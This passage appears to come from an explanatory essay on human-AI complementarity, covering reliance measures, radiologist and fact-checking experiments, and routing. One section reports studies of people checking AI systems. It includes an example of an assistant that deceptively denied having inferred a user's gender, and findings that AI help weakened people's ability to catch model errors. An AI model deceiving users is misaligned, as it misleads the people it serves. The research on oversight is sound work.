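The *reliance level* is the share of disagreements in which the assisted person follows the model. The doctor and the model disagree on 170 X-rays. The assisted doctor follows the model on 120 of them, correctly in 84 cases and incorrectly in 36. The reliance level is therefore 120/170, or 71%.

Guo and colleagues use this number in their 2024 framework to divide the shortfall into two parts. They imagine a rational decision-maker who has to follow the model exactly as often as the doctor did but may choose the cases. This decision-maker ranks the disagreements by how much likelier the model is than the doctor to be right, then follows the model from the top of the list until the quota runs out. If $R$ is the rational benchmark, $R^m$ is this decision-maker's accuracy and $B$ is the assisted person's accuracy, then

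$$R - B = \underbrace{(R - R^m)}_{\text{reliance loss}} + \underbrace{(R^m - B)}_{\text{discrimination loss}}$$

*Reliance loss* is the performance lost by following the model too often or too rarely overall. *Discrimination loss* is the performance lost by following it in the wrong cases, for a given level of reliance.

The best rule for the X-rays is to follow the doctor in the 50 disagreements over poor images and the model in the other 120. The assisted doctor also follows the model 120 times, so the reliance loss is zero and all 3.2 points are discrimination loss. The doctor's score is what we would expect from someone who followed the model in about half of the disagreements over poor images and 79% of the others.

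Two other doctors could have the same accuracy for different reasons:

| | Original doctor | More trusting doctor | More sceptical doctor |
|---|---|---|---|
| Disagreements in which the doctor follows the model | 120 | 150 | 90 |
| Accuracy | 84.8% | 84.8% | 84.8% |
| Best accuracy at that reliance level | 88.0% | 86.2% | 86.0% |
| Reliance loss | 0 | 1.8 points | 2.0 points |
| Discrimination loss | 3.2 points | 1.4 points | 1.2 points |

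Telling the sceptical doctor how accurate the model is might help. The original doctor already follows the model the right number of times but needs to know when it is wrong.

Researchers often define appropriate reliance as following the model when it is right and overruling it when it is wrong. Guo and colleagues argue that this definition leads to contradictions. For example, the original doctor seems to rely on the model too much, because the doctor wrongly follows it 36 times and wrongly overrules it 26 times. But the doctor would have scored higher by following the model every time, which suggests too little reliance.

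Their own measure, reliance loss, can also mislead. A loss of zero means the doctor follows the model as often as would be best for someone who chose perfectly when to follow it. If this doctor can't learn to choose better, the hospital would gain 0.2 points by having the doctor follow the model every time.

This doctor could gain at most 3.2 points by learning how image quality affects the model's errors. Other cues could raise the benchmark, and the oracle ceiling of 91% is 6.2 points above the doctor's score. Understanding the model better might not recover all of the loss because, as Guo and colleagues point out, people can also choose badly when they misjudge their own chance of being right.

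### Where people lost accuracy in three experiments

Guo and colleagues applied this method to three published experiments. They divided each loss by the attainable gain, so a total above 1 means the pair did worse than the better source alone. For the X-rays, the discrimination loss would be 3.2/3, or about 1.07.

As Bansal and colleagues had suspected, people followed the AI more often than was ideal on their law-school admission questions, but this reduced people's performance very little. Most of the loss came from following the AI on the wrong questions (the discrimination loss), and explanations did not significantly reduce either loss. The main analysis uses the upper estimate of the benchmark, so it probably exaggerates the discrimination loss, but that loss was still the larger of the two under the lower estimate. Making people generally more cautious about the AI would therefore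 have helped little.

In Lai and Tan's experiment on fake hotel reviews, the attainable gain was close to zero and people did worse than the AI alone in every condition. Guo and colleagues compared two groups who saw the AI's answer, one with a heatmap explaining it and the other with the AI's overall accuracy. The reliance losses were similar, but people who knew the accuracy had a smaller discrimination loss. This is odd, because overall accuracy is the same for every review and so can't show which answers to doubt. Perhaps the heatmap led some people to overrule good advice because the reasons looked weak. Dividing by such a small attainable gain also magnifies any noise in the losses.

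In the third experiment, by Fogliato, Chouldechova and Lipton, people predicted whether defendants would be re-arrested. Some saw the AI's recommendation from the start, while others made their own prediction before seeing it. The original analysis found no clear difference in accuracy. In the reanalysis, people who predicted first had a lower reliance loss but a slightly higher discrimination loss. Predicting first seems to have brought them closer to the right level of reliance on the AI without helping them recognise its mistakes.

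### Errors that people can learn

Poor image quality is an easy cue to learn, because it is visible and the doctor is right in 80% of the disagreements over poor images. Suppose the doctor learns the correct answer after every X-ray. In the first 100 X-rays, about five disagreements will involve poor images, and there is a 94% chance that the doctor will be right in most of them. If the model's errors were less consistent and the doctor were right in only 60% of such disagreements, that chance would fall to 68%, and almost a third of doctors would at first conclude, wrongly, that the model is usually right when they disagree over poor images.

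Narrower patterns take longer to learn. If the model was unreliable only on poor images of the wrist, and these accounted for a fifth of the disagreements over poor images, the doctor would need about 500 X-rays to see five examples. Without feedback, the doctor would notice the disagreements but never find out whether the model was right.

Training could save people from having to discover these patterns themselves. *Effective Human-AI Teams via Learned Natural Language Rules and Onboarding* (2023) cites 2019 work by Bansal and colleagues on how people's mental model of an AI affects their accuracy. Participants in that work formed this model while using the AI. The 2023 paper adds an onboarding stage before use, with a "human-AI card" that covers people's performance as well as the AI's.

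Including human performance matters because the doctor also misreads 90 of the 150 X-rays that the model misreads. A card that listed only the model's weaknesses would mostly direct the doctor to X-rays that the doctor also misreads. A more useful card would describe where the doctor is right and the model is wrong.

Software can help find such groups. The 2023 paper describes methods that search numerical representations of images for clusters of model errors. A hospital could run a similar search on the disagreements in its four-cell table, provided it checked the resulting rules on new X-rays.

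The same paper cites evidence that stating a model's overall accuracy strongly affects people's trust at first, but that the effect fades quickly once they see the model at work. A stated accuracy of 85% might therefore temporarily change how much a doctor relies on the model, but it wouldn't show the doctor which X-rays to question.

Updates can also make what people have learned about a model obsolete. *A Bayesian Framework for Human–AI Collaboration* (Amin, Bennouna and colleagues, 2026) cites another 2019 paper by Bansal and colleagues, which found that an update can make an AI more accurate but worsen the pair's performance by increasing overreliance. Suppose an update corrects 30 of the 40 errors that only the model made on poor images, but adds 15 errors on other images that the doctor reads correctly. The model's accuracy rises from 85% to 86.5%, but the accuracy of a doctor who keeps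 using the best rule for the old model falls from 88% to 86.5%. Retraining the doctor on image quality wouldn't help, because image quality no longer identifies a group of disagreements in which the doctor is usually right.

### Confidence that separates right from wrong

When no visible feature marks the model's errors, its confidence might help identify them. In *The Importance of Metacognitive Sensitivity in Human-AI Decision-Making*, Li and Steyvers (2025) study how reliably a person or a model is more confident when right than when wrong, which they call *metacognitive sensitivity*. One measure of it is the AUC (area under the curve), which here is the chance that a randomly chosen correct answer has a higher confidence score than a randomly chosen wrong one. An AUC of 0.5 means that confidence is useless for spotting errors, and an AUC of 1 means that it separates right answers from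 wrong ones perfectly.

Sensitivity is different from calibration. If the model reported 85% confidence on every X-ray, it would be perfectly calibrated but have an AUC of 0.5. Developers can often correct poor calibration afterwards by rescaling the scores, but they usually have to change the model to improve sensitivity.

Li and Steyvers consider a rule that adopts the model's answer when its confidence implies a higher accuracy than the person's, and the person's answer otherwise. Let $h$ be the person's accuracy, which is the same on every case, and $\theta$ the model's. Let $d$ be the gap between the model's average confidence when right and when wrong, on a log-odds scale and in standard deviations. The combined accuracy is

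$$h\big[\theta\,\Phi(r) + (1-\theta)\,\Phi(r+d)\big] + \theta\big[1-\Phi(r)\big], \qquad r = \frac{\mathrm{logit}(h) - \mathrm{logit}(\theta)}{d} - \frac{d}{2}$$

where $\Phi$ is the cumulative normal distribution. The first square bracket is the share of cases that the rule gives to the person. For a doctor who is 80% accurate, the formula gives:

| Model's accuracy | Confidence with an AUC of 0.60 | Confidence with an AUC of 0.85 |
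|---|---|---|
| 80% | 82.3% | 88.6% |
| 85% | 85.4% | 90.5% |

An 80% accurate model with informative confidence would help this doctor more than an 85% accurate model with uninformative confidence. The figures are optimistic for the example hospital, because the formula assumes the doctor does equally well whether the model's confidence is high or low. If the X-rays on which the model has low confidence are also hard for the doctor, handing them to the doctor helps less.

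Li and Steyvers checked their theory against the distorted photographs from the 2022 work by Steyvers and colleagues, and confirmed that a less accurate partner can produce a more accurate pair. Predicted and simulated accuracies correlated at 0.92. The simulation used the same images to learn how confidence related to accuracy and to test the rule, so it probably overstates the gains a little. A computer rather than a person also made the final choice. Li and Steyvers cite a 2025 study by Steyvers and colleagues as evidence that people can use such signals. In that study, language models that accurately expressed their confidence in words helped people tell right answers from wrong ones.

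### An experiment in which people came close to the limit

People handled advice very well in an experiment by Tejeda Lemus, Kumar and Steyvers (2022), reported in *An Empirical Investigation of Reliance on AI-Assistance in a Noisy-Image Classification Task*. The 132 participants, recruited online, sorted 256 distorted photographs into 16 everyday categories, such as bear or bicycle. Each participant worked with one of three versions of an image-recognition network: one less accurate than people, one about as accurate and one more accurate.

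Participants had the AI's advice for 48 images and then worked without it for 16, a cycle that repeated four times. The advice was a grid of the 16 categories, with the AI's probability for each shown as a shade of green, so a confident prediction appeared as one dark square and an uncertain one as several pale squares. Participants rated their confidence in each answer and learned the correct answer after every image.

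All three versions of the AI improved people's accuracy, including the one that was less accurate than people. Tejeda Lemus and colleagues found that people came close to the oracle ceiling with every version. Even when people had little confidence in their answer, they did much better than they would have by copying the AI.

This result is surprisingly good, and the grid may explain part of it. If a blurred animal looks to a person like either a bear or a dog, and the AI gives some probability to both a cat and a dog, the person might settle on "dog" even though neither the person nor the AI would have chosen it alone. The ceiling leaves out this kind of gain.

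Tejeda Lemus and colleagues suggest that people did well because they are experts at recognising everyday objects, because rating their confidence made them think, and because they learned from feedback how the AI behaved. They did not vary any of these conditions, so we can't tell from the experiment which of them mattered. A doctor reading X-rays might share the expertise, but would rarely get immediate feedback.

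### Explanations that point to new information

Another way to help people choose is to show them what the model can add to their own judgement. Guo and colleagues (2025) tested this with 421 people, who each estimated the prices of 12 houses, first alone and then with an AI's prediction. Participants saw six facts about each house, but two of these, the year of remodelling and the quality of the materials, were labelled only "Feature X" and "Feature Y" and shown on an altered scale, so they could make little sense of them.

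One AI used all six facts and the other only the four that people could understand. The researchers added noise to the first AI's data so that both had nearly the same average error, 14.3% and 14.5% of the price. They estimated that the six-fact AI could reduce error by 4.6 percentage points, and the four-fact AI by 2.0 points, for someone who already made the best use of people's own guesses.

One group of participants saw only the AI's predicted price. A second group also saw a standard explanation, called SHAP, which lists how many dollars each fact added to or subtracted from that price. A third group saw the same list with highlights on the facts through which the AI added most to what people already knew. Guo and colleagues chose the highlights using price estimates that other people had made without the AI. A hospital could choose highlights in the same way if it recorded the decisions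 its doctors made unaided.

With the six-fact AI, people reduced their average error by 6.0 percentage points when they saw no explanation and by 6.9 points when they saw the highlights. Those who saw the standard explanation reduced theirs by 5.9 points, so it had no detectable benefit.

Highlights did not help with the four-fact AI. People who saw them improved by 5.3 points, while everyone who used that AI improved by 6.0 on average. If the three groups were about the same size, people without highlights must have improved by about 6.3 points with the four-fact AI, slightly more than the 5.9 points for people without highlights who used the six-fact AI. The six-fact AI's extra information seems to have helped only when the explanation drew attention to it.

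Guo and colleagues describe the experiment as a proof of concept because they built the difference in information into it. The experiment also had no group that revised its estimates without an AI, so part of each reduction may come from looking at the same house twice. The missing group doesn't affect the comparison between explanations.

### Radiologists who combined good information badly

*Combining Human Expertise with Artificial Intelligence* (Agarwal, Moehring and colleagues, 2023; last revised November 2025) found much less benefit among professionals. The researchers asked 227 radiologists to read chest X-rays from a set of 324 past patients and estimate the probability of various conditions. They separately varied whether the radiologists saw an AI's probabilities and whether they saw the patient's clinical history, such as the referring doctor's notes and laboratory results. The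 AI, a 2019 algorithm called CheXpert, used only the X-ray.

Most of the radiologists (159) read each patient's X-ray once. Another 33 read the same 60 patients' X-rays with and without the AI and the patient's history, in every combination, waiting at least two weeks before seeing a patient again. The remaining 35 read 50 patients' X-rays first without the AI and then with it. The repeated readings showed how the AI changed a particular radiologist's view of a particular patient.

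Agarwal and colleagues used the average judgement of five chest specialists as the correct answer. A panel can make the same mistakes as the radiologists, but the main results held under several other definitions of the correct answer.

The AI was more accurate than 78% of the radiologists. Its AUC, the chance that it gives a patient with the condition a higher probability than a patient without it, was 0.85. A statistical combination of the AI's predictions and the radiologists' unaided judgements reached 0.88. Among patients with similar AI predictions, the radiologists gave higher probabilities to those who had the condition, so their judgements added information to the AI's. Seeing the clinical history reduced the radiologists' average error by 4%, measured as the distance between their stated probability and the panel's yes-or-no verdict.

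Seeing the AI's predictions moved the radiologists' estimates 18% closer to the AI's but did not significantly improve their accuracy on average. The predictions improved the radiologists' performance when the AI was confident that a condition was absent and worsened it when the AI was unsure. They helped radiologists who had been uncertain, but worsened the performance of those who had been confident that the condition was absent.

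To explain this, Agarwal and colleagues estimated how radiologists update their beliefs:

$$\log(\text{odds with AI}) = b \times (\text{evidence from the AI}) + d \times \log(\text{odds without AI})$$

Someone who combined the information perfectly would have $b = d = 1$ and would count only the evidence the AI adds to what they already know. The best-fitting version had $b = 0.26$ and $d = 0.87$, so the radiologists gave the AI's evidence far too little weight. They also treated it as independent of their own evidence, although both came largely from the same image.

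Treating the AI's estimate as independent evidence can move a radiologist in the wrong direction. Suppose 10% of patients have a condition, and the radiologist puts one patient's chance at 50% while the AI says 30%. Taken by itself, the AI's 30% looks like evidence of disease because it is well above 10%. With a weight of 0.26, it would raise the radiologist's estimate to about 59%. But if the AI usually gives 60% to patients whose X-rays look this suspicious, 30% is lower than expected and should lower the radiologist's estimate.

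Agarwal and colleagues sorted the radiologists' assessments by what would happen if the radiologists treated the AI's evidence as independent. Negative numbers in the table mean the AI reduced the average error.

| Effect of treating the evidence as independent | Share of assessments | Observed change in error | Change with ideal use |
|---|---|---|---|
| Right direction, not too far | 24.7% | −0.111 | −0.238 |
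| Right direction, too far | 53.8% | +0.033 | −0.009 |
| Wrong direction | 21.5% | +0.043 | −0.083 |

The observed changes, weighted by their shares, almost exactly cancel out, which explains the lack of an average benefit. Ideal use of the same advice would have reduced the error by about 0.08, over a third of the experiment's average error of 0.22. No radiologist could achieve the full reduction, because that would require knowing exactly how the two sets of judgements relate to the truth.

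Distrust or lack of interest probably doesn't explain the results. Bonuses for accuracy made no significant difference, about 60% of the radiologists had used AI tools before, and few thought this AI was inaccurate. Before starting, the radiologists received statistics on the AI's performance and 50 example X-rays with its output. Such examples show how the AI responds to an image but not when it is wrong. Participants in the photograph experiment got feedback after every answer, which might explain some of the difference, although recognising a bicycle is also a very different task from reading an X-ray.

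Agarwal and colleagues conclude that, until radiologists get better at combining the AI's predictions with their own information, either the AI alone or an unaided radiologist should read most of the X-rays. A radiologist who sees the AI's prediction would rarely be the best choice. A hospital that can't use the AI alone therefore has a stronger reason to train its radiologists to use the predictions well.

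### Counting the same evidence twice

Amin and colleagues analyse the mistake of treating shared evidence as independent. In one of their examples, a disease affects one person in 1,000, and a doctor and an AI each flag 70% of people who have it and 1% of people who don't. A patient with one flag has a 6.5% chance of having the disease. If the evidence is independent, a patient with two flags has an 83.1% chance. But if the AI always repeats the doctor's verdict, a doctor who assumed independence would put the chance at 83.1% when it was still 6.5%.

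Their main model concerns a person who estimates a number. The person and the AI each base their estimate on a set of equally useful clues, and the overlap $\lambda$ is the share of the AI's clues that the person already has. Precision is one divided by the variance of an estimate's error, so more clues give higher precision. Let $\tau_H$ be the precision of the person's clues, $\tau_A$ that of the AI's and $\tau_0$ that of what everyone knows beforehand. If $T$ is the sum of these three precisions, someone who treats the two sets of clues as independent has an average squared error of

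$$\frac{1}{T}\left(1 + \frac{2\lambda\,\tau_A}{T}\right)$$

The error would be $1/T$ if no clues overlapped, and the fraction inside the brackets is the proportion by which overlap increases it. With $\tau_0 = \tau_H = 1$, an unaided person has an error of 0.50. The last three columns show the error of a person who has the AI's advice and counts shared clues twice.

| Precision of the AI's clues | AI alone | 20% overlap | 60% overlap | 80% overlap |
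|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.25 (weak) | 0.80 | 0.46 | 0.50 | 0.52 |
| 1.00 (equal to the person's) | 0.50 | 0.38 | 0.47 | 0.51 |
| 1.20 (stronger) | 0.45 | 0.36 | 0.45 | 0.50 |

If the AI shares less than half of its clues with the person, its advice always helps. Above half, it helps only if

$$\tau_A > (2\lambda - 1)(\tau_0 + \tau_H)$$

A weak AI with a high overlap therefore does harm, because it adds little new information and makes the person too sure of what they already believed. In this example, complementarity is impossible once the overlap reaches 75%, and the best choice is the unaided person or the AI alone, whichever is more accurate.

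Amin and colleagues argue that $\lambda$ should stay roughly constant as AI improves, provided new versions draw on the same sources of information. The correlation between the person's and the AI's errors would still rise, because in this model it equals $\lambda\sqrt{\tau_A/\tau_H}$. An old measurement of error correlation may therefore be too low for a new version, even if the overlap in information is stable.

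They also predict that the AI alone will eventually outperform the assisted person if AI keeps improving and people keep counting evidence twice. But the AI might run out of useful clues before then. If a doctor learns a lot from examining the patient and the AI has access only to the X-ray, the doctor may remain useful despite the double counting.

The model probably overstates the danger for people like the radiologists, because it assumes that they give the AI's evidence its full weight. If a person gave it only 26% of that weight, as Agarwal and colleagues estimated, then under the same model even a very weak AI would help at any overlap below 87%. Giving the AI's evidence less weight protects people from counting evidence twice, but it also limits how much they can gain from a good AI. The comparison is rough, since the radiologists were diagnosing conditions rather than estimating numbers,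 and Amin and colleagues have not yet measured $\lambda$ in a real task.

As a remedy, they suggest training AI to predict what people miss and designing interfaces that make people less likely to count evidence twice. The hospital can also check for the problem in its four-cell table. A doctor who knew both accuracies but assumed that the errors were independent would expect to be right 96% of the time when the model agreed. In fact, the doctor and the model agree on 830 X-rays and are right on 740 of them, or 89%. If the hospital's policy were to order another scan whenever the chance of an error exceeded 5%, that doctor would order no further scans for these 830 X-rays, and all 90 shared errors would go unnoticed.

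## Whether estimates from unaided people predict assisted results

In the X-ray example, the doctor working alone is right on 60 of the 150 X-rays that the model misreads. When shown the model's answer, the doctor is still right on only 24 of those 60. A tester who had recorded only unaided decisions would not have predicted this drop. The example is invented, so only experiments that record both unaided and assisted decisions can show whether real people give up so many correct answers.

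The loss matters less if the hospital uses *routing*, in which a computer gives each case either to the model or to a doctor who never sees the model's answer. The doctor works unaided, so the four-cell table roughly describes what will happen. The loss matters a lot when the model advises the doctor, because advice can change the answers that the table records.

### Whether people still catch the model's errors

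Shi, Christ and colleagues (2026), in *Towards Human-AI Complementarity for AI Safety*, assembled 3,957 questions from eight datasets, mostly about tasks that arise when people check AI systems. For example, participants judged whether an AI assistant's message was deceptive or whether a household robot should refuse an instruction. The 416 participants, recruited online, gave 35,613 judgements. Three people answered each question in each condition, and their most common answer counted as the human answer.

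Unaided people were right on 62.5% of the questions and the model, Claude Sonnet 4.6, on 65.3%. People were right and Sonnet wrong on 12.7%, which puts the oracle ceiling at 78.0%. These results are promising by the standards of the earlier sections, because people and Sonnet are similarly accurate and each makes many errors that the other doesn't.

The researchers then tried two kinds of help. In *Top-N assistance*, people saw up to three candidate answers from Sonnet, each with a short reason, in random order and without Sonnet's confidence. In *iterative subtask delegation*, Gemini 3 Flash Preview split the question into smaller ones, filled in the answers it was confident about and left the rest to the person. Overall accuracy hardly moved, at 61.7% with Sonnet's candidates and 64.5% with Gemini's subtasks. The published rates are enough to work out what happened underneath:

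| | Unaided people and Sonnet | With Sonnet's candidates | Unaided people and Gemini | With Gemini's subtasks |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Both right | 49.8% | 54.6% | 49.2% | 56.5% |
| Only the model wrong | 12.7% | 7.1% | 13.2% | 8.0% |
| Only people wrong | 15.5% | 10.7% | 14.2% | 6.9% |
| Both wrong | 22.0% | 27.6% | 23.4% | 28.6% |
| Oracle ceiling | 78.0% | 72.4% | 76.6% | 71.4% |
| Error correlation (phi) | 0.39 | 0.62 | 0.41 | 0.68 |
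| People's accuracy when the model is wrong | 36.7% | 20.6% | 36.2% | 21.8% |

With help, people caught about 40% fewer of the model's errors. They also made fewer errors where the model was right. These two changes nearly cancelled out, so anyone who looked only at overall accuracy would have concluded that the help did very little.

The unaided table was partly right. People with Gemini's subtasks did slightly better than both unaided people and Gemini, and on the held-out questions their lead over Gemini (66.5% to 64.9%) was larger than chance would easily explain. This is complementarity by the usual definition, although Sonnet alone scored 67.0% on the same questions. The gain came from people accepting more of Gemini's correct answers, while they corrected fewer of its mistakes. Such an improvement would not suit a hospital that wants a second reader mainly to catch the model's misses.

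Some details suggest why the catches disappeared. When Sonnet's favourite candidate was wrong but another on the list was right, only 11% of people who picked from the list chose the right answer on the deception questions, and 16% did on questions about which of two replies a user preferred. With subtasks, Gemini usually left people little to do. On the questions about cultural knowledge, it filled in 96% of the subtasks, and in 86.5% of sessions it filled in all of them.

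In one deception question, an assistant told a user that "my demographic trend" made an eating disorder less likely, which presumed that the user was male. It then claimed to have no information about the user's gender. All three unaided people called this deceptive. Sonnet's preferred answer was "not deceptive", with the correct reading listed only as an alternative. Two of the three people who saw Sonnet's list gave the wrong answer.

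### A smaller study with a less clear result

Xu, Dahmani and colleagues (2026) had tried similar help a few months earlier in *Toward Human-AI Complementarity Across Diverse Tasks*. They gave it only on questions where their model, GPT-5-mini, was least confident, and the results cover 122 of these. People saw the model's two most likely answers with explanations, which the paper calls *top-2 assistance*. Individual accuracy rose from 28.4% to 38.3%, just above the model's 37.7%.

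People's accuracy rose by 17.4 points when the model was right and by 5.3 points when it was wrong, though the smaller gain was not statistically significant. Xu and colleagues take this as evidence of overreliance. It's weaker evidence than the fall in the larger study, because accuracy on the model's errors did not fall on average, and finding one gain significant and the other not doesn't establish that the two differ. Majority answers, however, were right slightly less often with assistance. Of the model's 76 errors, unaided majorities were right on 19 and majorities with top-2 assistance on 17.

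The paper's version of subtask delegation did worse than no help, with individual accuracy of 26.3%. The paper states that both kinds of help raised accuracy, but its table does not support this for delegation. Majority answers improved on tasks that split naturally into separate look-ups, by 10 points on factual search questions and 25 points on questions about long texts. Delegation produced no right answers on 17 questions about whether an assistant was behaving suspiciously, where random guessing would have got about half right.

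The reason seems to be that GPT-5-mini divided up the topic of the conversation instead of the question of how the assistant was behaving. Given a conversation about gardening, it wrote subtasks about gardening, so nobody was asked whether the assistant was doing anything suspicious. The model also assembled the final answer from the pieces, so people never gave their own verdict. An unaided baseline could not have predicted this, because the failure came from how the researchers set up the collaboration.

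### How much weight the comparison can bear

Shi and colleagues ran their conditions as separate online studies and have no record of random assignment, so different kinds of people may have ended up in each. The unaided people also had more practice on the robot questions. Eleven of them supplied three answers to each of 640 questions, or about 175 answers each, while the 43 people who worked with subtasks gave about 45 each. Judging that many robot plans probably made the unaided people better at it, so experience could explain some of their advantage on that dataset.

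The researchers compared people's answers with those Sonnet and Gemini gave on their own, but the models' advice also differed somewhat from those answers. On two factual datasets, the models could search the web when answering alone but not when advising. On one of these, a set of search questions called FACTS, people with Sonnet's candidates scored 26.3 points lower than unaided people. Poor advice must account for some of that gap, in addition to any poor use of good advice.

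The team caught two mistakes. First, an older batch of unaided answers had given some questions more than seven human votes, against about three in the assisted conditions. Larger groups vote more accurately, so this made unaided people look better than they were. If independent doctors are each 80% accurate, a majority of seven is right 96.7% of the time and a majority of three 89.6%, so panel size alone could make advice appear to lower accuracy by 7 percentage points. Second, on the culture questions, the software that read people's answers discarded 25.8% of the unaided ones because of their formatting, but almost none from the subtask screen, where the form constrained what people typed. This accounted for most of the apparent benefit of subtasks on that dataset.

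The 78.0% ceiling doesn't estimate what people could add in ordinary use, because the researchers included a dataset only if a screening model scored below 70% on it. They most often rejected a dataset because the model did too well. On a rejected test of hidden flaws in computer code, for instance, the model scored 95.8%, so people could have corrected at most 4.2% of its answers. The rule makes sense for a study of complementarity, which needs model errors that people might correct. The weighting described earlier can't correct for these exclusions, since the study contains no cases from the excluded tasks.

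None of these problems explains the main result very well. The fall was similar in size with two models and two quite different kinds of help. It also appeared on the robot questions with detailed unsafe plans, where unaided people were right 89.7% of the time and assisted people 81.2% or 84.9%. A randomised comparison might show a smaller fall, but it would be surprising if it showed none.

### Whether routing can collect the gain

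If advice makes people repeat the model's errors, one remedy is to withhold it. Jain, Bridgers and colleagues (2025), in *Human-AI Complementarity*, did this successfully for fact-checking. Their 475 unaided participants judged whether 1,918 sentences written by Google's Gemini were accurate. A separate AI fact-checker searched the web, quoted what it found and gave a verdict. The researchers ran it 50 times on each sentence and measured its confidence as the share of runs that gave the most common verdict.

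| | Accuracy |
|---|---|
| One person | 75.1% |
| Majority of the people who rated a sentence | 80.6% |
| AI fact-checker | 87.7% |
| AI where confident, people elsewhere | 89.3% |

People took over when the AI's confidence was 62% or lower, which happened on 280 sentences. On those, the AI was right 60.5% of the time and the people's majority answer was right 71.3% of the time. An advantage of 10.8 points on 14.6% of the sentences gives the overall gain of 1.6 points. Jain and colleagues picked the 62% cut-off because it was among the best on these same sentences, so the gain would probably shrink a little on new ones. But combining people and the AI also beat the AI alone at a range of other cut-offs, which suggests that the choice of cut-off doesn't explain the whole gain.

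Attempts to repeat this on other tasks have been disappointing. Xu and colleagues compared people with GPT-5-mini on long texts, science questions, puzzles and conversations with deceptive assistants. The model was right on 68.9% of the 952 test questions, and the majority answer among people was right on 49.9%. On only 8.9% of questions was the model wrong and the majority right. The best rule for routing questions to the model or to people reached 69.3%, a gain of 0.4 points, or about four questions. Xu and colleagues estimated they had about a 5% chance of detecting an effect that small, so the result is consistent with either a small gain or none.

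Shi and colleagues had more errors to work with, but routing still gained little. They tried 260 combinations of dataset, confidence measure, calibration method and pairing of people with a model. For each combination, they report the routing rule that did best on the test questions, which favours routing. Even so, the average result was 0.3 points below the better of the two sources on that dataset. Across all the held-out questions, routing between unaided people and Sonnet gained at most about 0.9 points, while perfect routing would have gained 12.

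Many of the rules rarely sent questions to people. One rule, which used both people's and Gemini's confidence, selected Gemini's answer on all 3,163 questions and so missed all 418 errors that people could have corrected. Another selected people's answers on only 54. When Sonnet gave the same wrong answer five times in a row, its confidence gave no grounds for consulting anyone else, and this alone blocked 39 corrections on unsafe robot instructions. Routing did no better when applied after people had received help. People who had worked through Gemini's subtasks were more confident, so the rule selected their answers more often, including those in which they had copied a mistake.

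### Why fact-checking came out better

Rishub Jain helped to lead all three studies, and they are similar enough to compare. The most important difference is in how people did on the cases where the model was unsure. In the fact-checking study, people were clearly better than the AI on those cases. In the study by Xu and colleagues, the majority answer from unaided people was right on 35.2% of them and the model's answer on 37.7%, so handing those cases to people gained nothing on average. A low confidence score is useful for deciding which cases to give to people only if people do better than the model on those cases, and often the question is hard for everyone.

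Xu and colleagues tried 39 ways of measuring GPT-5-mini's confidence on deception tasks, and none identified the model's own errors with an AUC much above 0.5. Rescaling the scores can't fix this. Shi and colleagues found AUCs of 0.73 for Sonnet and 0.68 for Gemini over mixed tasks, which is better but still leaves many confident mistakes.

The kind of task also seems to matter. Routing did comparatively well on factual search questions in both later studies. With GPT-5-mini, it raised accuracy from 86.7% to 88.3%. With Sonnet, it reached 85.8%, compared with 81.2% for Sonnet alone and 80.4% for people alone. People can look up facts themselves, so they may succeed where a model has invented a plausible answer. According to Xu and colleagues, all 12 of the factual questions that people got right and GPT-5-mini got wrong needed only one simple search.

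Jain and colleagues also tested ten versions of the assistant on the 280 low-confidence sentences. People relied on the AI too much when they saw its verdict, reasoning and confidence. Showing them only search results and quotations helped when the AI was right and did no harm when it was wrong. With this help, the combined system reached 91.3%. If the cut-off was unchanged, people must have been right on about 85% of the 280 sentences.

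This is the best evidence that the loss of catches is avoidable. Showing people a quotation plausibly helps because they still have to decide what it implies, rather than just agreeing with a verdict. The later studies mostly showed people candidate answers, so their results don't contradict this finding. Evidence-only help hasn't been tested as thoroughly on tasks such as spotting deception, where it's less obvious what the evidence would be.

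As the fact-checkers improved with practice, search results and quotations stopped helping them, and the more leading kinds of help became harmful. Results from a pre-deployment test with newcomers may therefore not hold for people who have done the job for months. The studies that give each participant a single session can't detect this change.

### Doctors and judges

Most of these participants were online workers judging unfamiliar material, and professionals might be more likely to keep their own answers. The radiologists in Agarwal and colleagues' study did keep theirs, but on average the AI's predictions still didn't make them more accurate. Their unaided readings correctly showed that their judgements and the AI's predictions could complement each other, but didn't show how badly the radiologists would combine the two.

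The bail trial in Dane County had a similar result outside medicine. Judges who saw the formula's recommendation made decisions closer to it, but not detectably better ones. A tester with only the unaided judges' decisions could have counted their disagreements with the formula, but could not have predicted how many would disappear when judges saw the recommendation, or whether the decisions would improve as a result.

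Routing looks more promising in medicine. *A framework for assessing joint human-AI systems based on uncertainty estimation*, by Konuk, Welch and colleagues, used ultrasound images of ovarian tumours from 3,652 patients at 20 centres. About 14 doctors had assessed each patient, and laboratory examination of the tissue established the correct diagnosis. The researchers calculated what would happen if a model read the images first and passed those it was unsure about to a doctor.

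On images from types of ultrasound machine that the model had never seen, this arrangement scored about 4% higher than either doctors or the model on F1, a measure that balances missed cancers against false alarms. It also took 75% less of the doctors' time. Beyond a certain point, sending more cases to doctors made the results worse. As with the fact-checkers, the researchers report each model's results at the setting that worked best on the test data, so the gains look somewhat larger and more dependable than a hospital should expect.

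No doctor in this study saw the model's answer, so the calculation has a sound basis for routing but doesn't measure the effect of advice. Konuk and colleagues make the same point about their framework. Testing an arrangement in which the second reader sees the first reader's opinion would require new data on people's decisions or a reliable simulation of them. Even the routing estimate could be off, because a doctor who receives only the cases that were difficult for the model may read them differently than if they were mixed in with easy ones.

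### Allowing for lost catches

A tester who has only unaided data can still ask how bad the loss would have to be before it ruined the plan. Let $b$ and $c$ be the numbers of model-only and human-only errors, $k$ the share of the model-only errors on which the assisted person keeps the right answer, and $s$ the share of the human-only errors that the advice corrects. If nobody changes an answer on which both agree, the assisted person beats the model when

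$$k\,b > (1-s)\,c$$

The left side is the number of times the person rightly overrules the model, and the right side is the number of times they wrongly overrule it. For the X-rays, $b$ is 60 and $c$ is 110.

| Catches that survive the advice ($k$) | Corrections the doctor must accept to beat the model |
|---|---|
| 100% | 51 of 110 |
| 56% | 77 of 110 |
| 40% (original example) | 87 of 110 |

The middle row uses the net fall that Shi and colleagues found with Sonnet's candidates, from 36.7% to 20.6%. There is no reason to think X-ray doctors would lose exactly that share. But a plan that works only in the top row depends on people behaving as if they had never seen the advice, and the experiments give little support for that assumption. The original doctor accepts 84 corrections, which would be more than enough in the first two rows but three too few in the last.

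This calculation can rule out an unpromising model with little effort, because if $b$ is tiny, no realistic value of $k$ will make the model helpful. It can't show that a promising model will succeed, since $k$ and $s$ depend on the interface, the users and their experience. Measuring $k$ and $s$ requires showing the advice to real users.

### Running the model silently

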